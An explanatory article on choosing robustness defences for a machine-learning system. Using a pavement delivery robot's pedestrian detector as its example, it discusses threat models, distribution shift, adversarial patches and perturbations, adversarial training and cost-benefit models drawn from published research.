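# Choosing which robustness techniques to build into a machine-learning system

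## What does it mean to assume a threat, and why must a developer choose?

A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. A developer collects inputs with the right answers attached, adjusts the model until its answers mostly match, and then releases it into conditions that will differ from the examples somehow. *Robustness* is the model's ability to keep performing when its inputs change. Inputs can change in endlessly many ways and no model copes with all of them, so the word needs a complement: robust to *what*? Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, build the answer into their definition. Somebody has to specify a domain of potential changes to the data, and also a tolerance, meaning how far performance may drop before the model counts as having failed. (A model that helps doctors make decisions gets a much smaller tolerance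 than a spam filter.)

A *threat model* is a written statement of which attacks or changes a system should withstand and, if there is an attacker, what that attacker wants, knows and can do. The term comes from computer security. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, measure a system's security against the goals and capabilities of the adversary its designers had in mind, so calling a system secure is meaningless until someone describes that adversary. A threat model can also cover changes that nobody intends, such as bad weather.

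Suppose a company builds a small wheeled robot to carry parcels along city pavements. A neural network draws a box around each pedestrian it finds in images from the robot's front camera, and the robot slows or stops when a box is close. The company trained the network on photographs from one city, taken mostly on dry summer days, in which people had marked every pedestrian by hand. The *training distribution* is the probability distribution those photographs came from, which covers both what the scenes look like and how often they contain people. A good test score on more photographs from the same source is evidence that the robot will do well on dry summer days in that city, but little evidence of how it will do in other conditions or cities.

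### Changes that nobody intends

Write X for an input (one camera frame) and Y for the right answer (to keep things simple, whether the frame contains a pedestrian). *Shift Happens* (2021) defines a shift as any change in the joint distribution of X and Y. Probability theory lets us split that distribution in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$$

It is useful to define a shift by which factor changes and which stays the same, as *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) does for the two best-studied cases. In a *covariate shift*, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. For example, frames get darker and wetter in winter, but a person in a heavy coat is still a person. In a *label shift*, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not. For example, when the company moves the robot from a quiet suburb to a shopping street, far more frames contain pedestrians, but the pedestrians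 look the same as before.

*Concept drift* is nastier: the right answer for the same input changes. Say the company decides that someone riding an electric scooter now counts as a pedestrian. A frame whose correct answer used to be "nobody" now has the correct answer "somebody", and some of the old hand-made labels are simply wrong. *Shift Happens* describes this kind of change as generally hard to adapt to, because the relationship between X and Y has changed in an unknown way. (Usage varies. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, apply "concept drift" to the general decay of a malware detector as malware authors change their techniques.)

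The company often can't rely on incoming data to reveal which shift has happened. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, under the paper's assumptions, data alone cannot separate label shift from covariate shift. As an invented example, suppose that in every 1,000 training frames, 100 contain a pedestrian, and that a blurry upright shape appears in 30 of those 100 and in 20 of the 900 empty frames. So 60% of blurry shapes are people. After the move, blurry shapes appear in 100 frames per 1,000 instead of 50. If this is covariate shift, 60 of those 100 frames contain a person, because P(Y|X) has not changed. If it is label shift, pedestrians must now appear in 280 frames per 1,000 to produce 100 blurry shapes, and 84 of those shapes are people. The camera stream looks the same either way, but the robot should treat a blurry shape quite differently at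 84% than at 60%. Hand-labelling a few dozen new frames would probably settle which shift occurred. Without new labels, someone has to assume one or the other, and *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) warns that the estimates from the two assumptions tend to differ conspicuously.

### Changes that somebody intends

An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately altered to make a model err. Two kinds matter most for the robot. A *bounded perturbation* is spread over the whole image, and its size, measured by a mathematical norm, is limited. Under the usual "ℓ∞" norm with a limit ε of 8/255, an attacker may change every colour value in the image, but none by more than 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, which people mostly don't notice. To use one on the robot, the attacker would normally have to alter the digital image between the camera and the network. An *adversarial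 patch* is a visible, localised pattern that makes the model err wherever it appears. Many patches can be printed, so anyone with a printer could stick one on a lamp-post or wear it on a shirt.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a taxonomy of such attacks, and its 2025 edition, NIST AI 100-2 E2025, is the nearest thing the field has to a common vocabulary. For predictive systems (those that classify or estimate, as opposed to generating text or pictures), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, sort attacks along four dimensions:

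- The stage. An attacker can interfere during training, for instance by *poisoning* the training data, or after release.
- The goal. An attacker may want to stop the system from serving its users (availability), make it give wrong answers (integrity), or extract information about the model or its data (privacy).
- The capabilities. The taxonomy lists six: control of training data, of the model, of the inputs it receives in use, or of its source code; the ability to send it queries; and a "label limit", which restricts whether the attacker can set the labels on training examples.
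- The knowledge. A *white-box* attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A *black-box* attacker has little or none and may only be able to send inputs and read the answers. "Gray-box" covers everything in between.

A patch on a lamp-post is then an attack on integrity, made after release by someone who controls part of the input. NIST calls this class *evasion*. Vassilev and colleagues describe physical attacks that use printed eyeglass frames to mislead face recognition and black and white stickers to mislead a road-sign classifier. They consider object detectors like the robot's harder to attack, because the attack has to work on many candidate boxes at different scales and survive changes in distance, angle and lighting.

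The main reason to assume a white-box attacker, even for a parcel robot, is to test the system against the worst case. An attacker's ignorance of the model also protects the system less than one might hope. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and an attacker can also train a substitute model, design the attack on that, and use it against the real one. An *adaptive attack* also takes the defence itself into account. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers in one project designed adaptive attacks that got around 13 published defences.

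The NIST taxonomy covers attacks and explicitly excludes design flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. A developer could easily miss this exclusion and use the taxonomy as a complete checklist, which would leave out threats that don't involve an attacker, such as winter conditions.

### Average loss and worst loss

Ordinary training solves this problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

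Here θ stands for the network's parameters, the millions of numbers that training adjusts. The pair (x, y) is an image with its right answer, 𝒟 is the training distribution, and L is the *loss*, a number that gets larger as the network's answer gets worse. The symbol 𝔼 means "average over". So: find the parameters with the smallest average loss. (Nobody has access to 𝒟 itself, so in practice the developer averages over the training photographs.)

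Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an opponent inside the average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Here δ is a change to the image, and 𝒮 is the set of changes the attacker may make. For each training image, the developer finds the change in 𝒮 that raises the loss the most, then chooses the parameters that keep the average of those worst-case losses small.

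The "max" is taken over the set 𝒮, so training can't begin until the developer specifies 𝒮. The set can't include every possible change. An attacker with unlimited changes could turn a photograph of a pedestrian into one of empty pavement while the label y remained "pedestrian", and no choice of θ would help. For a bounded perturbation, 𝒮 contains every δ that changes no pixel value by more than ε. For a patch, it contains changes of any size within one small region and none outside it. These two sets overlap very little, and the formula doesn't determine which one to use. Mądry and colleagues call this specification the "attack model" and make it the first step. Their guarantee that a small worst-case loss means no change will fool the network applies only to changes in 𝒮.

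They also had to show that the inner search is feasible, since finding a true maximum for a neural network looks hopeless. Their method, *projected gradient descent* (PGD), starts from a random permitted change. It calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel's value slightly would increase the loss, moves every pixel a small step in that direction, pulls the result back inside 𝒮 if it has left, and repeats. For five test images on each of two benchmarks, they restarted this search from 100,000 random points. The searches ended at many different places but at very similar loss values, which suggests that PGD gets close to the worst case most of the time. This isn't a proof, and they concede that isolated worse points may exist. A *certified defence* comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the output. The whole procedure of repeatedly attacking the current network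 and training it on the results is called *adversarial training*.

### Is an attack just another shift?

In one sense, most attacks are distribution shifts, since a shift is any change in the distribution. Papernot and colleagues trace most attacks to an adversary who modifies the distribution, so that the model receives data from a distribution other than 𝒟.

The remedy depends on how the new inputs are chosen. Ordinary learning theory, as Papernot and colleagues point out, guarantees a small *expected* loss, so a model can still give terrible answers in regions of the input space that are almost never sampled from 𝒟. Suppose the pedestrian detector fails on one kind of scene, which appears in one of every ten thousand frames. Nobody chooses rain to defeat the detector, so rain may bring a few more of those scenes, or none. An attacker searches for them and can then show the robot nothing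 else.

A second difference, which matters more for what gets built, is that an attacker can respond to retraining. If the problem is winter, the company can photograph winter, label the pictures and retrain, and conditions the next week will be much the same. If the problem is a patch, the company can photograph that patch and retrain, but the attacker can then design another patch against the new network. Because the distribution of attacks depends on θ, a fixed collection of attack images goes out of date once the developer has trained on it. Adversarial training therefore recomputes the attacks against the current parameters throughout training, which is why the "max" is inside the "min".

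Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021), in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, cover both situations with a rule Q that assigns each input a probability distribution over altered versions of it. A developer worried about attackers gives an input credit only if the model's answer survives practically every alteration that Q allows. A developer worried about drift gives partial credit equal to the share of alterations the answer survives. They also prove a result that they call trivial. Suppose a model is 95% accurate on the original data, the alterations change the true answer 1% of the time, and they change the model's answer 4% of the time. Its accuracy on the altered data is then at least 95 − 1 − 4 = 90%. This bound holds for that Q, which someone has to specify first.

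### Why not defend against everything?

Training against every conceivable attack is difficult, partly because protection against one set of changes may not extend to another and can even work against it. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) defines "mutually exclusive perturbations" as pairs of types for which robustness to one implies vulnerability to the other. In its experiments, models that covered several types at once usually made 5–10% more errors than models trained against each type alone. Some protection does carry over to other attacks, but a developer has to find out which. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports that training on one family of attacks, built from Gabor filters (roughly, striped textures), helped against several unrelated families, while training on JPEG-compression attacks did widespread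 damage.

Adversarial training can also lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained the same network with and without adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small photographs. They measured *clean accuracy*, which is accuracy on unaltered images, and *robust accuracy*, which is accuracy under a stated attack, here PGD with ε = 8/255. The network scored 95.09% clean and 0.00% robust without adversarial training, and 84.07% clean and 43.10% robust with it. The adversarially trained network made more than three times as many errors on unaltered images and still misclassified most attacked ones.

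On those figures, the second network is more accurate overall only if attackers have altered more than about one input in five, a rate a parcel robot will almost certainly never face. But overall accuracy treats all errors as equal, and an attacker can time an error to do the most harm. A company that cares only about the number of mistakes should skip this defence, while one that fears a single deliberate collision might still want it.

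Hou and Liu propose avoiding the choice with a single network that takes the expected attack strength as an extra input. It works well on CIFAR-10, with 93.85% accuracy on clean images and 45.16% under attack at ε = 8/255. On Tiny-ImageNet, the larger of their two networks reaches only 21.82% at that strength, compared with 39.61% for a network trained for the purpose. Someone also has to supply the attack strength, although Hou and Liu report that the network tolerates a wrong value, and the design covers only one family of attacks. It looks like an improvement for a developer who has already chosen to defend against bounded perturbations, but it doesn't help with patches or winter weather.

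The remaining drawback is the extra computation. Each training step includes an attack, which takes several passes through the network, and Mądry and colleagues found that robust networks also need to be considerably larger. Realistic attacks can require far more computation. Li and colleagues measured a training overhead of 76.8 times for one of their malware defences, which cut the attacker's success rate from 5.1% to 3.2%.

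NIST takes a similar position. In its report, Vassilev and colleagues write that a system optimised for accuracy alone tends to do worse on robustness and fairness, that one optimised for robustness may lose accuracy and fairness, and that in most cases there is no mathematically best compromise. Organisations "may need to accept trade-offs" and decide which properties to prioritise, depending on the system and its use. Vassilev and colleagues don't recommend an acceptable level of risk because it depends too heavily on the application, so the developer has to decide.

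Once the developer has made this choice, the technique follows fairly directly. *Drift monitoring* means using statistical tests after release to check whether incoming data or performance has departed from a reference. *Generic detection* means flagging unusual inputs by a rule or score that isn't tied to one named attack or shift. More than one row of this table may well apply to a robot.

| What the developer assumes | What gets built | When it acts | What it needs to know |
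|---|---|---|---|
| A known form of attack, such as a printed patch | Adversarial training on simulated attacks of that form | During training | The set 𝒮 of permitted changes, a way to search it, and the right answer for each altered input |
| An expected drift, such as the arrival of winter | Drift monitoring, with retraining or another response when a test raises an alarm | In use | A reference sample, which quantity to watch, and how large a drop is tolerable; for concept drift, also fresh labels |
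| An unknown anomaly | Generic detection, with a safe fallback such as stopping the robot | In use | What ordinary inputs look like, and how many false alarms are acceptable; no description of the anomaly |

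## How do developers decide which attacks and shifts to plan for?

Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, point out that computer security has no single agreed method for writing a threat model. The methods do tend to share some questions: who might want to abuse the system, what those people can do, how they would go about it, and how bad the result would be. A procedure that also covers changes nobody intends, such as snow, has four steps:

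1. Declare the *operating domain*, meaning the conditions (places, light, weather, users) in which the system is fit for use.
2. List the ways in which conditions could leave that domain.
3. List the people who would gain from an error, and what each of them could touch.
4. Rank everything on both lists by likelihood, harm and cost of defence.

### Where the robot may go

The company that makes the parcel robot might declare its domain as pavements in the city where it took its photographs, in dry weather, from an hour after sunrise to an hour before sunset. Every part of the declaration should match something the company has tested. "Daytime" would be too loose because it includes gloomy December afternoons, which hardly appear in the training photographs.

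Conditions can leave this domain in obvious ways, such as rain, dusk or a move to another city. They can also leave it in ways that are easier to miss, such as a replacement camera with slightly different colours, a dirty lens, or a carnival that fills the street with people in costume. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) give similar examples for self-driving cars that involve no attacker: stop signs blown over by the wind and pedestrians whose shirts have road signs printed on them.

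For each item on the list, the company can collect and label new photographs to widen the domain, keep the robot indoors, or find a way for the robot to detect the change and stop. A clock and a weather forecast are enough to enforce most of the declaration, but they won't reveal a dirty lens.

### Who gains from an error?

Suppose a delivery robot has four possible attackers. A thief wants the parcel, bored teenagers want to see the robot do something silly, a neighbour who hates robots wants it stuck, and a fraudster wants a collision that leads to a compensation claim. Only the fraudster needs the network to miss a pedestrian, because the other three would be happy if the robot stopped, and they can make it stop by standing in front of it.

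Which attacks to plan for depends partly on what an attacker can change. Anybody can change the street scene, but to alter the digital image between the camera and the network, an attacker would have to open the robot or break into its software. Evtimov and colleagues, who had full access to deployed systems with millions of users, found that this difference greatly affects the effort and expense of an attack. Someone with access to an image file can easily replace it, while a patch takes knowledge of machine learning and of the model, and a projected image takes a particular set-up or expensive equipment. They nonetheless cite a demonstration in which projected pictures of pedestrians, stop signs and lane markers made an autonomous vehicle stop or veer out of its lane.

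A thief who steals a robot also gets a copy of the network inside it. The company therefore can't assume that attackers know nothing about the model, however well it protects its servers.

*Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), a Microsoft guide for security reviews, has good questions for this step, including what trolling would look like for the product, how anyone would know if the outputs were wrong but raised no error, and whether anyone has attacked similar products. The guide rates an attack that forces a particular wrong answer "critical" but one that causes a random wrong answer only "important". That distinction doesn't suit the robot very well, since a missed pedestrian is equally dangerous whether or not the attacker chose the error. The guide also treats any scenario that could physically harm people as a catastrophic risk, which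 fits the robot better.

### Ranking the list

The company's ranking might look like this. The entries are illustrative judgements.

| Threat | Likelihood | Harm | Defence and its cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dusk and rain in winter | Certain | Collisions at walking pace | New labelled photographs and drift monitoring; moderate | Plan for it |
| Snow | A few days a year | Collisions | Keep the robots indoors; cheap | Leave it outside the domain |
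| Someone blocks the robot and takes the parcel | Likely | One parcel | Lock, alarm and tracker; cheap | Plan for it, outside the model |
| A printed patch that hides a pedestrian | Rare, but easy to copy once a design circulates | A collision, perhaps a staged one | A second sensor, or patch training, which can cost some accuracy | Add the sensor, then test whether training is worthwhile |
| A bounded perturbation of the digital image | Very rare | A collision | Ordinary security on the camera link; cheap | Skip adversarial training for it |
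| Something nobody listed | Unknown | Unknown | Generic detection, with stopping as the fallback; moderate | Keep some budget for it |

Developers can estimate harm fairly easily for a small robot that moves at walking pace, because it can do only limited damage. Likelihood is much harder to estimate, at least for attacks, and most of the decisions depend on it.

### Do researchers study the attacks that happen?

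Gilmer and colleagues argue that much of the research literature is a poor guide to likelihood. They sort attackers by the inputs they are free to produce:

- An *indistinguishable perturbation* starts from an image the attacker didn't choose, and nobody may be able to see the change.
- A *content-preserving perturbation* may be obvious as long as the content survives. People who stream pay-per-view boxing illegally crop or re-film the picture to get past automatic matching, and their viewers don't mind.
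- A *non-suspicious input* can be anything that looks real to an onlooker.
- A *content-constrained input* can be anything that delivers a payload, such as an advertisement in spam or working malware.
- An *unconstrained input* can be anything at all, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (July 2018) found no compelling example of a real product whose attackers would need to make changes people can't notice. Yet well over fifty defence papers had used similar rules, in which an attacker takes a random image from the data and changes it by only a small amount, as measured by a norm. The best-known example is the stop sign. Researchers had designed subtle alterations that make a car's network misread one, but an attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which works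 in any light and takes no knowledge of machine learning.

This is why the bounded perturbation ranks so low in the robot's table. The argument is weaker against the patch, because an attacker on a pavement can make changes as large and visible as he likes, and there is usually no guard watching the robot who might find a strange shirt suspicious.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, make a similar case from evidence about attackers. (An attacker using PGD computes the gradient to find which way to change each pixel.) In a February 2023 conference talk on the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues reported finding no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They also got data from a security company that uses a deep-learning detector to find phishing websites. In July 2022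 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority looked unlike anything in the training set, and in a small sample of the rest the researchers found tricks that have been around for decades.

The phishing data has a gap, though, because it includes only the 9,000 pages that the detector was uncertain about and human experts therefore had to check. A highly effective adversarial example would make the detector confident in the wrong answer, so it would not have been among them. Apruzzese and colleagues are cautious about whether real attackers compute gradients, writing "We cannot prove it (yet)."

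More recent papers haven't added much evidence on the question. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, still states that nobody has concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients, citing earlier work by Apruzzese and others. It adds reasons specific to its field: outsiders can't see the model or query it freely, and the features of network traffic constrain one another.

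An attacker can also do without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an adversary who makes random changes to a file, keeps whichever works best, and repeats. In a 2021 anti-phishing contest that Apruzzese and colleagues examined, the first- and third-place teams used only their knowledge of phishing, with 320 and 608 queries to a detector they couldn't see inside. The claim that real attackers don't compute gradients is therefore a decent reason to doubt that they use one particular method, but a much weaker reason to think the model is safe from them.

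### What practitioners report

The most detailed survey is by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Between 21 April and 6 July 2023, 271 people who work with AI in industry filled in an anonymous questionnaire, 201 of them completely. Most of the security-relevant questions were about access rather than whether respondents felt threatened. They covered whether a third party could see the training data, send inputs to the model, read its outputs, or obtain the model itself.

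Only 4.1% of respondents reported the access needed for a white-box evasion attack, compared with 34.6% for black-box evasion. Query limits tended to be either very strict or absent, with 36.5% of respondents allowing outsiders no queries, about 16% allowing fewer than 100, and about 16% allowing an unlimited number. The attacks in eight of the eleven black-box papers compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents had a limit in that range.

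Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they do in practice. That seems right for white-box attacks. The mismatch is smaller than it looks for queries, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows a million. About a quarter of respondents' systems allow at least 1,000 queries and would therefore permit such an attack.

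The sample leans towards Europe and North America, and people can only report the access they know about, so the true exposure may be larger. The survey is also three years old and presents its results as a snapshot. The robot doesn't fit neatly into the survey's categories, because anyone on the street can "query" it by holding something up to the camera and can read the answer by watching whether it stops.

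Older surveys asked about preparedness. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) cites one in which almost 90% of corporations and government bodies said they weren't equipped to protect their models. In a 2020 sample of 28 companies, only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models. These results don't show whether the threat is serious or so rare that organizations are right to neglect it.

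Few real-world attacks have been documented. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, collected eight supposedly real-world cases, mostly from a public list kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. Three were academic demonstrations, including a printed patch, worn on a hat, that defeats face recognition. Three were weaknesses that someone reported to the company concerned. One was Google's 2011 evidence that Bing was copying its search results, which required no machine learning by either company.

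That leaves one clear case of malicious attackers fooling a model for profit. Criminals in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a government office's facial recognition check and then obtained $77 million with false invoices. Raff and colleagues propose registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key instead of relying on faces.

### When does a robust model pay for itself?

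Raff and colleagues also offer a cost model, which replaces "rare" and "likely" with numbers. An ordinary model gives the right answer on a share A of normal inputs. A robust model is right on A − z, so z is the accuracy it gives up. Attackers have altered a share p of all inputs. An ordinary error costs c_n and an error on an attacked input costs c_a. Assume that every attack beats the ordinary model, and that the robust model does as well on attacked inputs as on normal ones. Leaving out the cost of training, the two models cost the same per input when

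$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a p \;=\; c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a p(1-A+z)$$

The ordinary model is on the left and the robust one on the right. The term c_n(1−p)(1−A) appears on both sides, so it cancels, and collecting what remains gives

$$p\,c_a\,(A-z) \;=\; (1-p)\,c_n\,z$$

The left side is what the robust model saves by resisting attacks, and the right side is what its extra mistakes on normal inputs cost. Solving for z gives the most accuracy that a robust model can give up and still break even:

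$$z \;=\; \frac{p\,c_a\,A}{p\,c_a + (1-p)\,c_n}$$

The paper's equation differs from this one because both the published version and the 2023 preprint drop a factor of z when simplifying, leaving c_n where c_n z belongs. With equal costs, the printed equation reduces to pA = 1, which would require a perfect model under constant attack. The paper then uses z = Ap, which follows from the correct equation, so this looks like a misprint that didn't affect the conclusion.

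Here are three cases for a model that is 95% accurate. The last column is based on a less generous assumption, that the robust model stops only half as many attacks, which halves the left side of the break-even equation.

| Share of inputs attacked | Cost of an attack relative to an ordinary error | Most accuracy the robust model can lose | Accuracy it must reach | Accuracy it must reach if it stops half as many attacks |
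|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.95 points | 94.05% | about 94.5% |
| 1% | 100 | about 48 points | about 47% | about 63% |
| 0.01% | 100 | about 0.9 points | about 94.1% | about 94.5% |

In the middle row, attacks cause about 95% of the ordinary model's total cost, so reducing them is worth accepting a model that is wrong more than half the time, though a real company would more likely switch the system off. The top and bottom rows give nearly the same answer because, when attacks are rare, the answer depends almost entirely on p multiplied by the cost ratio, which is 1% in both rows. A company that is unsure of p by a factor of 100 is therefore unsure of the answer by about the same factor.

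Break-even points calculated from measured accuracies are just as sensitive to the cost ratio. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about 11 points in the CIFAR-10 networks that Hou and Liu trained. If an attack costs the same as an ordinary error, the training breaks even when one image in five is altered. If an attack costs 100 times as much, it breaks even at about one in 390.

Training costs count against the robust model. If D is the extra cost of the robust model spread over every input it will ever process, and both kinds of error cost the same amount c, the robust model is worth using only when c is greater than D/(Ap − z). If z is at least Ap, no value of c justifies it. Raff and colleagues say that robust training can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation. That looks high for ordinary PGD training, where a ten-step attack makes each training step take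 about eleven times as much computation, although the larger networks it needs add more.

They recommend that most companies don't build robust models, and support this with a grid of attack types and attacker knowledge:

| Attack | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning the training data | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Extracting the model or its data | Solvable by other means | Solvable by other means | Impractical |
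| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

The entries are their own judgements about an average company, and others disagree. Marshall and colleagues called data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning, whereas Raff and colleagues put its probability at about zero. The survey by Grosse and colleagues supports a position in between. Only 6.6% of respondents had publicly accessible training data, but 48.1% started from a model that someone else had trained, which an attacker could poison instead. The "Impractical" rating in the white-box column rests on the argument that anyone with that much access has easier ways to do damage. This argument is persuasive for a hospital, where an intruder could edit the patient's record, but less so for a robot that someone could steal and take apart.

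### Putting a ceiling on the attack rate

A company can do better than guess p. Raff and colleagues recommend that every developer, worried about attacks or not, have people carefully label a random sample of the inputs that the model has handled, because this puts a probabilistic ceiling on p. They don't give the formula, but it is short. If a share p of all inputs are attacks, the chance that n randomly chosen inputs include none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Set that equal to 5% and solve for p:

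$$p_{\max} \;=\; 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{n}$$

So if the robot company checks 3,000 random frames and finds no attack, its 95% upper bound on p is about 0.1%. If it also believes that an attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, then by the break-even formula a robust model may lose at most 8.6 points of accuracy. A loss of 11 points, like the one on CIFAR-10, would be too large, but a loss of two would be acceptable. To lower the bound to 0.01%, the company would have to check about 30,000 frames.

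The bound holds only if the frames are independent draws. A robot waiting at a crossing films the same lamp-post hundreds of times, and those frames count as roughly one observation. The people checking the frames must also be able to recognise an attack. They would spot most patches, but they would notice a bounded perturbation only as an unexplained error, if at all.

### Cheaper measures outside the model

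Raff and colleagues argue that a company can often lower p itself for less than the price of a robust model. They suggest three kinds of measure against evasion:

- *Access limits.* A service can require a credit card or a cryptographic key before it answers, so that getting in becomes harder than fooling the model. Hand-written rules can also restrict when the system acts on a prediction.
- *Audits.* Besides bounding p, these can flag odd behaviour. Someone in France who sends a translation service many language pairs, none of them including French, may be trying to copy the model.
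- *Expiring models.* An attack takes time to build, so a company that retrains every quarter may make it useless before it pays off.

The robot can use only some of these measures. Its developers can't require pedestrians to register before they pass the camera. A hand-written rule to stop whenever a distance sensor detects something close, whatever the network outputs, would work well. Regular retraining would help a bit, but an attack designed for one network often works on a similar one. Evtimov and colleagues add two measures that suit a moving camera. In their experiments, physical attacks fooled the network in some video frames and not in others, so inconsistent answers between frames may signal an attack. They also found that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even with full knowledge of the system. Reports of repeated strange encounters at the same corner could therefore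 expose someone who is still experimenting.

In their case studies, Raff and colleagues still want robust models after a break-in, when thieves may have the training data or the model, and when the company has to give the model to its users, who can then take it apart. Their example of the second situation is the antivirus product Cylance. Researchers extracted a list of trusted text strings from the software and found that malicious files containing those strings passed as harmless. Raff and colleagues regard robust methods as one of the few workable remedies in that situation. The parcel robot arguably belongs in the same category, since each robot carries a copy of the company's network and is unattended on pavements all day.

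### Attackers respond to incentives

All of this evidence about p comes from the past, and past rates predict the weather much better than they predict what people will do. A low attack rate may mean that the attack is hard, or that nobody has had a reason to try it yet. Such a reason can appear quickly if the company goes from ten robots to ten thousand, or starts to deliver medicines instead of sandwiches. Raff and colleagues accept this, and write that if a company improves only its standard security and its accuracy, an adversarial attack will eventually become the easiest way in. They want robustness in every company's long-term plan, and think governments, banks and firms that supply models to others should start assessing the risk now.

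Their equation can't represent any of this because it uses the same p for both models. In practice, the choice of model can raise or lower p. A weak model attracts more attacks once people learn that it is easy to fool. But an attacker who finds the network too hard to fool may just tip the robot over, and the company then loses the parcel despite having paid for robustness.

Although the reply doesn't show that the robot company should train against patches today, it does mean the company needs a list of events that would reopen the ranking, such as a stolen robot, a published patch that works on a similar detector, a much larger fleet, or a single confirmed attack in an audit. These events should be early warnings, because retraining and retesting a detector takes longer than printing a patch from a working design.

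## What do you build if you expect adversarial patches?

Under its ranking, the robot company would respond to printed patches by adding a second sensor, then testing whether training is worthwhile. Suppose one of the early warnings now arrives, and somebody publishes a printable pattern that hides its wearer from a detector much like the robot's. Researchers still produce such patterns. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents one that a person can attach to their body.

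The company can train its network on simulated patches, add a component that finds and removes patches, or use a certified defence. Each requires some description of the patch, and the results depend heavily on how well that description fits the patches attackers use.

### Training against the wrong attack

You could take a network already trained against bounded perturbations and hope that it also resists patches. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested this on two classifiers, one that recognised the faces of ten people and one that recognised road signs. Classifiers name what is in a picture but don't have to locate it.

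In the face experiment, the attacker could change only the pixels inside a pair of eyeglass frames, which covered 6.5% of the image. Under strong attacks, the most robust of the networks trained on bounded perturbations recognised fewer than 40% of the faces. It had also become worse at unaltered photographs, with a clean accuracy below 70%. (Wu and colleagues call this a drop of about 20%, but the original network scored 98.94% on its test photographs, so the loss looks closer to 30 points.)

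In the road-sign experiment, the attacker put stickers on 40 stop signs. Under the strongest attack, the ordinary network got 25% of them right, and the best network trained on bounded perturbations got 42.5%. *Randomised smoothing*, which classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and takes the most common answer, reached 62.5% on the signs but often fell to nearly zero on the faces.

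The training worked against the perturbations it was designed for, but those belong to a different 𝒮 from patches. Wu and colleagues checked this by attacking the same kinds of network with those perturbations. At ε = 8/255, PGD reduced the ordinary face network's accuracy to 0%, while one of the hardened networks still scored 73.62%. Against small patches, the training lowered accuracy. When a patch covered 5% of the image, the ordinary face network scored 80.69% and that same hardened network scored 48.26%.

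### Training on simulated stickers

The remedy keeps the "min" and "max" of adversarial training and replaces 𝒮 with something more like a sticker:

1. Slide a plain grey rectangle over a training image and record the loss at each position. Keep the position where the loss is highest.
2. Fix the rectangle there and run PGD on the pixels inside it, leaving the rest of the image alone. The limit ε is very generous, at half the colour scale in the face experiments.
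3. Train the network on the result, with the original right answer.
4. Repeat with other images, and compute each new attack against the current network.

The position search uses a blank rectangle because running PGD at every possible position would be far slower. Even with the rectangle, the search takes hundreds of passes through the network for each face photograph. Wu and colleagues therefore also tried a shortcut that uses the gradient to shortlist the 30 most sensitive positions (10 for road signs) and searches only those. The simulated attack succeeds if it causes any wrong answer, so the developer doesn't have to guess which wrong answer a real attacker would prefer.

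This table gives accuracy for the best version of each older method and for training on square patches with the full search.

| Training | Unaltered road signs | Stop signs with stickers, strongest attack | Faces, patch over 10% of image | Faces, patch over 20% | Faces, patch over 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.69% | 25% | 41.21% | 9.76% | 5.75% |
| Bounded perturbations | 96.95% | 42.5% | 34.38% | 23.54% | 19.02% |
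| Randomised smoothing | 98.22% | 62.5% | 36.26% | 24.68% | 16.02% |
| Simulated square patches | 92.51% | 90.5% | 97.29% | 63.23% | 44.14% |

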